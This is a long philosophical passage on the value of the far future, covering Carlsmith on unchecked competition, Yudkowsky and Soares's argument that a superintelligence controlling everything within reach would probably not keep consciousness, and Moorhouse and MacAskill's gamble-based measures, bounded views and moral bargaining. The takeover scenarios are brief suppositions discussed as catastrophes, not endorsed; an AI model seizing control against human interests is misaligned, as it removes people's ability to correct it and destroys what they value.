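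The other problem is harder to solve, because some rivals wouldn't want an agreement. Carlsmith imagines a group that wants only to grow as fast as possible. He calls its members locusts, though he has come to dislike the name because using it makes enemies of them in advance. Suppose burning up most of a galaxy lets you reach the next one 1% sooner. The locusts will gladly do it. People who wanted the galaxy for happy lives must either destroy what they were competing for or arrive second. They have little to offer the locusts in return for slowing down, since the locusts want speed.

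Carlsmith doubts that such a future would be mindless, though. Real locusts eat a field bare and don't plan ahead, so they would be very bad at conquering galaxies. Any that succeeded would need excellent spaceships and a very deep understanding of the universe. Whether their future would be bleak then depends largely on whether minds capable of this are conscious.

He also considers whether very intelligent beings would discover what is good and pursue it. Even if they did discover it, competition could favour those who cared about it less. Knowing mathematics makes a civilisation more powerful, but if being wrong about one branch were an advantage, enough competition would produce brilliant minds that were wrong about it.

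Some people trust competition because it has worked out well so far. Carlsmith answers with a story about a small fish that gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish may be glad that the process went this far, but it shouldn't conclude that creating a bigger fish would be a good idea.

So he thinks a good future may need firm limits on some kinds of competition, much as Bostrom did, but the limits disturb him. An authority strong enough to prevent locusts from ever arising could also prevent anybody from correcting its mistakes. Our present moral views are inconsistent and we often ignore them, so he doesn't want anyone to make them permanent. Even the 1% tax, which sounds mild, would require somebody to have the power to inspect every mind in every galaxy.

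### What a superintelligence would keep

A single world authority protects consciousness only if the authority cares about it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that one AI, or a few, could end up controlling everything within reach, and they think such an AI probably wouldn't care. The argument in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't depend on competition between minds. It has three premises:

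1. The most efficient way to plan doesn't use pleasure and pain, and probably doesn't involve consciousness of any kind.
2. In the long run, a feature of minds lasts only if it is the most efficient way to do something, or if somebody with enough power wants it for its own sake.
3. Nothing we know about how companies train AI makes it likely that the result will want consciousness or happiness for its own sake.

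It follows that a future shaped by a superintelligence would probably contain little consciousness, and perhaps none.

The premise about training concerns gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an AI's internal numbers so that it does better at its task. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no law by which this produces caring minds that want to go on caring, but they think it might produce conscious minds. Companies train AI to predict what people will write, and a system that is good at this may come to imitate some of what goes on inside people. It might even model a person in enough detail that the model is briefly conscious.

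But another supplement, *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* (2025), stresses that "Being conscious and valuing consciousness are different properties." People have an appendix without wanting their descendants to have one. An AI that found more efficient ways to do what its conscious machinery did might replace that machinery while keeping all its goals.

If forced to guess, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50 percent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. They wouldn't be shocked to be wrong, because pleasure and consciousness might be simple solutions to problems that many minds face. They think this is much less plausible for humour.

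This is not an estimate of how likely a universe without consciousness is. A superintelligence that cared nothing for consciousness might still contain a great deal of it, if good planning required it. One that cared about happiness might fill galaxies with tiny, blissful brains, which Yudkowsky and Soares would regard as a tragedy.

The premise about what lasts needs qualifying, because features can also survive when nobody bothers to remove them. Whales still have small hip bones, millions of years after their ancestors stopped walking. A superintelligence would presumably remove useless features more thoroughly than evolution does, and saving even one part in a million of its resources would be worthwhile across billions of galaxies. But if some useful kind of thinking produced consciousness without using extra resources, removing consciousness would save nothing. The argument therefore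 depends mostly on the premise about efficient planning.

### Whether thinking can do without consciousness

Yudkowsky and Soares support that premise with the example of a sneeze. The feeling of sneezing is separate from the muscles that force air out of your nose, and in principle someone could wire up a body without a brain so that it sneezed and felt nothing. They think the machinery that produces a thought is likewise separate from the machinery that makes us feel ourselves thinking it, since a pocket calculator does sums without a mathematician's experiences. But a calculator doesn't do most of what a mathematician does, such as wondering whether she has misunderstood the question. That sort of self-examination seems more likely than arithmetic to need consciousness.

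The second example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The whole procedure can be written as one equation, with no term for awareness. So there is no obvious contradiction in the idea of a superb planner that isn't conscious.

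However, AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody could build it. A real mind can't consider every possibility, so it has to decide what to pay attention to, what to remember and when to distrust its own conclusions. Several theories of consciousness locate consciousness in these shortcuts. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that consciousness might depend on something the equation leaves out. (They also note that some of the programs AIXI considers would be so detailed that they could contain whole universes with conscious observers.) AIXI is therefore poor evidence about efficient minds, which are what the premise concerns.

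Their best argument is that there are usually many ways to do the same job. Fireflies glow through a chemical reaction in their own cells, while deep-sea anglerfish carry glowing bacteria. Mammals chew with teeth, and birds grind their food with swallowed stones. In the 2000s and 2010s, many enthusiasts wrongly insisted that the only realistic way to build a general AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. Evolution produced minds that can think about themselves in one way, and it would be surprising if no engineer could find another.

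Fireflies and anglerfish both produce light, but they use different chemicals. Consciousness may be like the firefly's chemicals, in which case other minds could perform the same functions without it. Or it may be like the light, and every design that performs those functions will have it, however different the parts are. We can't tell which comparison is right because we don't know what consciousness is.

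One possibility Carlsmith considers is that consciousness comes with having a detailed model of yourself and keeping track of your own mental states. Any sophisticated AI would probably need to do that, so consciousness would last even if nobody wanted it to. Consciousness may instead be just one of many solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, or a by-product that does nothing useful. In either case, there is much less reason to expect it in AI. He compares building a conscious machine to building a flying one when you don't understand flight and can never test the result. You could give it wings and feathers and make it look very like a bird, but it probably wouldn't fly.

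### If it is a by-product, if it is useful, or if it needs biology

If consciousness is a by-product, it would last as long as whatever produces it. If every mind that models itself well is conscious, competition would preserve consciousness even though consciousness itself gave no advantage. But if consciousness comes only from the particular way human brains model themselves, it would vanish as soon as somebody found a better way.

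In discussing physicalism, Carlsmith points out a difficulty with supposing that consciousness does nothing. We talk about our experiences, and talking is a physical event. If consciousness had no effects, it would be a coincidence that our reports of it were true. This is a good reason to think that consciousness does something in us, but it gives us no reason to think that nothing else could do the same job.

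If efficient minds do need consciousness, it would survive even under a superintelligence that didn't care about it, but perhaps only in small amounts. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some very deep reflection might be conscious even in its most efficient form, but they doubt that an AI trying to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would spend most of its matter and energy on such reflection. If only a millionth of the computing behind Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives were conscious, it would still amount to 10⁵² lives, far more than the 10³⁵ he estimated for biological people. On a linear view, 99.9999% of the possible value would still be lost.

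Competition would also preserve whichever conscious experiences were useful. A mind that constantly worried about its targets might work as hard as one that loved its job, and so might a Vulcan, which is conscious but feels neither pleasure nor distress. Competition would favour pleasant experiences only if happy minds were more productive. So even if we discovered that consciousness is indispensable, we couldn't conclude that the minds that survived would be glad to exist.

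If consciousness depends on biology, digital minds would lack it without anyone having to remove it. Carlsmith expects biological brains eventually to do only a very small part of a mature civilisation's thinking. Conscious beings would then become rare because cheaper hardware did most of the thinking, and they would last only if someone kept protecting living bodies. People who are sure that computers can't be conscious have the most reason to fear this outcome, though they often find worries about AI overblown.

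Carlsmith thinks the case that consciousness depends on biology is weak. He imagines that you open your head and find a computer made of gold, and that somebody then runs the same program on a computer made of silver. The silver version would behave just as you do, and it would look inward and report that it was conscious by exactly the same steps, none of which depends on the metal. If aliens had tossed a coin to decide whether to make you from gold or silver, it would be strange to say that you were lucky to be conscious.

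But brains aren't known to be computers running a program that we could copy. Philosophers often imagine replacing your neurons one at a time with artificial parts, so gradually that you never notice a change. Carlsmith points out that this might be physically impossible. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and so much else in the brain has adapted to ATP that replacing it might require redesigning the whole system. He also takes seriously the objection that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. These points weaken some arguments for digital consciousness, but as he says, they don't show that consciousness needs biology. Even if a brain is hard to rebuild part by part, a very different machine might still be conscious.

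### Evidence from current AI

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported that language models show structural signatures of a global workspace, the kind of broadcasting that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. Brains and language models are built from very different parts, so if both really have a workspace, many other capable minds may develop one too.

That would still not show that language models experience anything. The broadcasting theory may be false, or it may be true only of workspaces that do more than these do. Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have picked up a human way of organising information rather than discovering it independently. We also can't infer from today's models whether a superintelligence would keep the arrangement after looking for a more efficient one.

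Carlsmith describes a case that would be much more persuasive, in which AI systems that have never come across any human discussion of consciousness invent their own word for something about their inner lives and puzzle over it just as we do. He would guess that these systems were conscious. No current chatbot could pass this test, because its training data is full of human discussion of consciousness.

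The other recent evidence is a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad of 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimates were a 90% chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. The sample was small, and people who choose to study digital minds may be more inclined than most to believe in them. The respondents also had no agreed theory of consciousness on which to base their estimates.

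If the 90% is about right, biology is probably not essential, and the bleakest of the three possibilities is unlikely. But the respondents' forecasts for 2030 and 2100 were only about whether anyone would create a digital mind. Someone could accept all those medians and still agree with Yudkowsky and Soares's guess, because digital minds that existed in 2100 would still exist a thousand years later only if there were a reason for them to.

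## How much is lost if the theory of value is wrong

Even if people find a reason to keep conscious minds in existence and have the power to do it, they could choose the wrong lives for those minds. If the objective list view is true but they follow hedonism and fill the galaxies with blissful machines, they might lose most of the value they could have achieved, and nobody living there would complain. To estimate that loss, we need a way to assign a number to the value of a whole future.

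### Measuring a future with a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, do this with gambles, much as Christiano did when he defined a good successor. They stipulate that extinction, with no worthwhile successors, is worth 0 and that a best feasible future is worth 1. (A best feasible future needn't be perfect. It is at the 99.99th percentile of the ways things might turn out.)

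We can value any other future *F* by comparing the certainty of *F* with a gamble that has a probability *p* of a best feasible future and a probability 1 − *p* of extinction. When *p* makes the two equally good, *v*(*F*) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if more than 0.9.

Valuing a future worse than extinction requires a different gamble. Suppose you are indifferent between extinction and a gamble with a 90% chance of a best feasible future and a 10% chance of some hellish future. If extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, then the hellish future's value *v* satisfies 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *v* = 0, so *v* = −9.

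We can apply the measure to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost however they like. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Many of us would refuse to exchange this for a 60% chance of something even better and a 40% chance of extinction. If we are right to think the gamble worse, common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.6. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it may be worth far less, though they admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. They add that someone can think a gamble has better prospects and still think it wrong to risk other people's lives on it.

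Our sense of what is nearly perfect may be unreliable. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggests that medieval peasants would probably have mistaken a rich country today for Cockaigne, their mythical land of plenty, though we know how far these countries are from perfect.

A low score also doesn't mean a bleak future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse warned readers not to think of a future worth 0.00001 as hollow. Our world with all the pain removed might score no higher, and a future with that score could contain far more joy and discovery than everyone has had so far.

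The measure works only for theories that compare every pair of futures and satisfy the other standard rules for ranking gambles. Parfit's view may not qualify, because he thought very different goods were only imprecisely comparable. On his view, there may be no exact *p* at which the gamble and the future are equally good.

### Surviving and doing well

MacAskill uses the measure to compare two ways of improving our prospects. One is to raise the chance that we survive this century, meaning that we avoid a nearly worthless future caused by extinction or a takeover by AI systems without value. The other is to raise the expected value of the future if we survive. His technical term for that value is "Flourishing". The overall expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by Flourishing. In his example, a survival chance of 80% and a value given survival of 10% give 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

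- If we removed every threat to survival, the expected value would be 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
- If we made sure that any future we survived to see was a best feasible one, the expected value would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

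If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best possible, the ratio of the gain from improving the future to the gain from securing it is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*). This ratio is very sensitive to both numbers. MacAskill once put *F* below 1%, and at exactly 1%, with *S* at 80%, the ratio would be 396. He later raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. If someone thinks we have only a 20% chance of surviving, but that the future will be half as good as possible if we do, the gain is 0.1 from improving the future and 0.4 from securing it. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who consider catastrophe very likely, which would presumably include Yudkowsky and Soares.

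The ratio compares complete solutions to two problems, and nobody can deliver either one. To decide what to work on, we would need to know how much a year's work could change each number. MacAskill considers this the weakest part of his case, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have broadly similar priority.

### Multiplying the factors

One reason to expect a low value given survival is that a good future may need many things to go right together. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a model in which a future's value is the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A single very low score then makes the total value low, even when the average score is high. Six factors scored at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. If the 0.03 were 0.9, the product would be about 0.64.

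Suppose a future's score is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages ½, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so the mean score is (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. Half of all futures score below 0.01, a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. A few high-scoring futures pull the mean up almost to the 75th percentile.

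Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the best feasible score in this model, but their official definition sets it at the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. With that score, the average future would be worth about 5% of a best feasible one, and fewer than one future in a hundred would be mostly great.

Almost all of this pessimism comes from multiplying the five scores. If we averaged them instead, a best feasible future would score about 0.92 and the average future 0.5, so the average future would be mostly great. Yudkowsky's examples of futures missing one thing give some support to multiplying, but they are much more convincing for consciousness than for novelty.

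A product of positive numbers also can't be negative, so a galaxy full of torture scores close to 0 in this model, about the same as extinction, although almost everyone would think the torture far worse. Letting the factors go below zero would give strange results, because two factors at −0.5 multiply to give +0.25. We would need to subtract suffering separately. Moorhouse says that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider them unimportant or very unlikely.

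The factors may not be independent, either. People wise enough to treat digital minds well are probably more likely to think carefully about diversity and suffering too. At the extreme, if all five scores were always equal, the average future would score 1/6, more than five times as much as before, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. But some goods may compete. A civilisation that uses every star to produce as much pleasure as possible will probably have less variety, and then the average product is lower than the model predicts.

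### Why linear views are so demanding

On a linear view, each galaxy adds value according to how well somebody uses it, whatever happens in the others. The value of a future is then roughly *r* × *e*, where *r* is the share of all reachable resources that a civilisation uses and *e* is how well it uses them compared with the best possible use. Using 70% of the resources 70% as well as possible gives 0.49, so even that future isn't mostly great.

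Common-sense utopia does badly both in how many resources it uses and in how well it uses them. A perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, assuming that nobody else made good use of the other galaxies. A linear view also implies that some arrangement of matter is best and that we should repeat it as often as we can. For a hedonist, that arrangement is hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very few other arrangements to be even half as good per unit of resources.

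They expect this because a few extreme cases dominate many things we can measure, such as wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers. Experiences may be similar. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said he would give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating, but point out that the two had very similar brains and that other kinds of mind might have much higher peaks.

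Even if we are unsure how much better the best arrangement is than a happy human life, the expected gap is still large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best arrangement is twice as good and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. Its expected value is then about 102 times that of a happy human life, and almost all of that comes from the 10% chance.

The survey of peak experiences also suggests that human joy varies greatly, but we can't infer from this how many arrangements come close to the best one. If physics limits pleasure to a little above the human peak, many kinds of life might be more than half as good as possible. On a linear view, coming close to the best outcome would then still require most of the galaxies, but they could be used in many more ways.

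Linear views can also seem fanatical. If there are 10²² stars within reach, then on a linear view a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system is worth at most about 10⁻²² as much as a near-best future. A gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is worth about 10⁻⁵ as much, so it is at least 10¹⁷ times as valuable as the guaranteed utopia.

### Bounded views

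Putting a ceiling on value seems the obvious remedy. The formula *x*/(*x* + 1), from the nine-cell model of the Saturation View, keeps value below 1. If one unit of *x* is the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around one star, that utopia is worth 0.5, halfway to the ceiling.

This works only if we leave out everyone else in the universe. Suppose distant aliens have already produced a million units. Our first unit then raises the value of the universe by about one part in a trillion, and our second raises it by almost as much. As long as the aliens produce far more than we could, doubling our resources nearly doubles the difference we make, so in practice the bounded view is as demanding as a linear one.

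We could instead apply the ceiling only to what humanity adds, but this can make us prefer a plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose a coin toss has settled whether the aliens produced 0 units or 10, and we don't know which.

- Plan A adds 12 units either way, so the universe ends up with 12 or 22.
- Plan B adds 23 units if the aliens produced nothing and 2 if they produced 10, so the universe ends up with 23 or 12.

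Plan B's worse result for the universe is the same as Plan A's, its better result is better than Plan A's, and its two results are equally likely. But Plan A scores 12/13, or 0.92, while Plan B averages only 0.81.

Someone who accepts this oddity has to decide how to count bad things. She can cap the goods and the bads separately and then subtract the bads from the goods, or she can subtract first and then cap the result. The table compares both methods with a linear view, on the assumption that each good star system contains one unit of good, each bad one contains one unit of bad, and none of the good ones could be better.

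| Future | Linear | Capped separately | Capped jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² good star systems | 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| The same, but one system is bad | Almost 1 | Just under 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| Half good and half bad, with one extra good system | 10⁻²² | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

The third row contains Moorhouse and MacAskill's most surprising result. If we cap goods and bads separately, a civilisation that fills the reachable universe with happiness fails to be mostly great because one part in 10²² of it is bad. This depends on several assumptions:

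1. The ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes.
2. Goods and bads have equal limits.
3. A single common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the limit on goods.
4. The bad star system is as bad as common-sense utopia is good.

The goods then contribute at most 1, and the bads take away at least 0.5.

One bad star system would mean something like a hundred billion people in misery at any time, and it isn't absurd to think that this would be a terrible stain on any civilisation. It is stranger that a second hundred billion victims would matter less than the first, which is the "cheap suffering" problem again. If we removed the limit on bads to fix this, one bad system would cancel the happiness of all the others, and two would make the whole future worse than extinction. We could instead raise the limits so that it took a million good systems to get halfway, but then common-sense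 utopia would be worth only about a millionth, and the view would begin to resemble the linear one.

A joint cap is much less demanding, since a future can contain a great deal of suffering and still come close to the ceiling. The bottom row shows a drawback. When two enormous collections of good and bad lives cancel out exactly, one extra happy star system turns a future no better than extinction into one halfway to perfect. Without a limit on how bad things can get, a joint view may also imply that extinction is preferable, since small chances of vast suffering would again dominate.

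The theories that are easiest to satisfy therefore have a low ceiling, count only what humanity adds, and let happiness offset suffering before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse also describes a more personal outlook that would be easy to satisfy, in which you want your own part of the universe to be as you like it and the rest to be free of moral horrors. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these outlooks are a narrow and rather implausible set, but some readers may find the oddities of joint capping easier to accept than the linear view's low valuation of common-sense utopia.

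### Averaging over theories

Most of us aren't certain of any of these theories. A natural response is to take an average, giving each theory as much weight as we think it deserves. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three theories that we consider equally likely:

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
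| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53, so we should prefer it to a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction.

But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future is equally important on all three theories, which has a peculiar consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If we always give the best feasible future a value of 1, this discovery makes any good of a familiar size less than a billionth as valuable as before on the unbounded theory. The discovery alone would almost stop the theory from influencing ordinary decisions.

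We could instead scale the unbounded theory to match the one bounded only above on the value of the worst future. Neither theory limits how bad suffering can be, so perhaps that future is equally bad under both. To make the two values match, we multiply every number in the unbounded column by 10,000.

This change can reverse our decisions. Suppose a cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. With the numbers in the table, the cautious plan averages 0.53 and the ambitious plan about −333. After the multiplication, the cautious plan averages about 167 and the ambitious plan about 1,667. The ambitious plan looked far worse than extinction before the multiplication and now looks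 about ten times as good as the cautious plan, even though our confidence in each theory has stayed the same.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible methods of comparing theories attach more importance to a best feasible future on the unbounded theory than on the bounded ones. If so, being unsure gives us little excuse to settle for common-sense utopia. They don't claim to know which method is right.

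### Keeping options open

A civilisation that can't say which future is best could try to delay the choice. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) recommends aiming for viatopia. Forethought, his research group, defines this as an intermediate stage at which society is already heading for one of the best futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be like. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. For a civilisation, the equivalent might be a low risk of catastrophe, many moral outlooks, and a habit of making major decisions slowly and thoughtfully.

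This differs from designing a utopia, and also from what Forethought calls protopianism, which means fixing obvious problems one at a time. Protopianism could bring quick benefits but close off much better futures. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* was nevertheless attracted to something like it. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and asked why we should steer for one tiny island we will probably miss when we could improve the ship and reach waters much better than our own. MacAskill could accept most of this, since viatopia is largely about improving the ship. They would disagree about improvements that led to a pleasant society but left no way to reach a much better one.

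Viatopia still requires some early decisions. The interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* lists how widely to spread power, whether AIs and future generations should have any, and when to make the major choices. MacAskill compares the task to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which set a process and left most outcomes open. Someone would also have to prevent impatient people from seizing galaxies in the meantime, and an authority able to do that could itself close off options, as Carlsmith feared.

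### Whether reflection would settle it

Waiting helps only if people use the time to get closer to the truth. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether long reflection with superintelligent advisers would bring nearly everyone to the right view. Such reflection would certainly correct many factual mistakes, and much moral disagreement depends on those mistakes.

They doubt that reflection would bring people close enough to agreement. People who start with similar values may move further apart the longer they reflect. Two people could reflect for centuries, both become hedonists, and still disagree about which possible experience is the most pleasant. If there are no objective moral facts, it is hard to see what would lead them to exactly the same answer, and on a linear view, nearly the same answer may not be good enough.

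If there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to agree on them but may not care. If you learned that after millions of years of thought you would conclude that your partner's happiness matters no more than a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. People may also avoid an argument if they suspect it would oblige them to give up something they love. MacAskill and Moorhouse think widespread agreement on the right view, with the will to act on it, is unlikely, though a smaller group might achieve it.

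### Dividing the galaxies

That smaller group could bargain with everyone else. Suppose Nadia is a hedonist with a linear view and wants hedonium in as many galaxies as possible. Tom has a bounded view and wants flourishing human communities. If *s* is the share of all resources that goes to his communities, he values the future at *s*/(*s* + 0.0001), so 1% of the resources gives him a value of 0.99. He doesn't mind how the rest is used, provided nobody suffers there.

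If they struggle for control with even odds of winning everything, each can expect about 0.5. If they instead agree that Nadia gets 99% and Tom gets 1%, each ends up with 0.99.

The bargain is a little harder if each of them already owns half. Nadia would gain 0.49 by having 99%, but Tom would drop from almost 1 to 0.99, so she has to offer him something in return. He might want the stars nearest home, or to use his share sooner, and she wouldn't care where or when she made her hedonium. A single civilisation torn between their two views could make the same division without bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend something similar, because giving a small fraction of all resources to the theories that are easiest to satisfy takes very little away from the others.

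The gains mostly disappear if both parties have linear views. Suppose Priya wants as much wisdom in the universe as possible. If she and Nadia each take half, each gets 0.5, which is no more than she could expect from an even chance of winning everything. If they instead created beings that are both blissful and wise, and these were 80% as good as possible by each woman's standard, each would get 0.8. But if the best arrangement for bliss excludes wisdom, such beings might be only 5% as good as possible by either standard, and the women would do better to keep their halves.

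People whose views are almost the same can have the least to gain from trading with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who agree that worship is what matters but worship different gods. No act of worship can satisfy both, but either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

### When bargains fail

Threats are the most serious danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment vast numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their galaxies. Even if the people threatened always give in, they lose resources they would have used well. If they sometimes refuse, the suffering happens. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and use the other 99% perfectly. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the bad counts a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than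 extinction. On a view that caps the value of goods and bads separately, far less than 1% could be enough to spoil the future. Laws against blackmail exist today, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that any legal system could rule out every such threat and also be acceptable to everyone.

Bargaining also works only if the people who hold the best view, whichever it is, have something to bargain with. If a dictator or a handful of companies controls everything, probably none of them will hold that view. A majority could also ban something that a minority values enormously, as most rich countries have banned psychedelic drugs. Most voters might find hedonium disgusting and outlaw it everywhere, even though Nadia would have paid them a lot to allow it in one remote galaxy.

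A bargain could be easier to reach early, because most people today would be delighted with wealth and security for themselves and their families, and might gladly trade their claim to distant galaxies for them. Once they have all the comfort they can use, they may start to want galaxies for their own sake, as collectors want paintings, and then they will be much harder to satisfy. But an early bargain would also commit people before they had done much of the reflecting that was supposed to guide them.

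Dividing the galaxies can't protect a linear view from a mistake about consciousness. Suppose Nadia and Tom keep their agreement, and her hedonium turns out to feel nothing. Tom still has 0.99, because his human communities are as good as he hoped. Nadia's 99% of the universe is worthless by her own standard, and the only pleasure left in the universe is whatever Tom's people feel.
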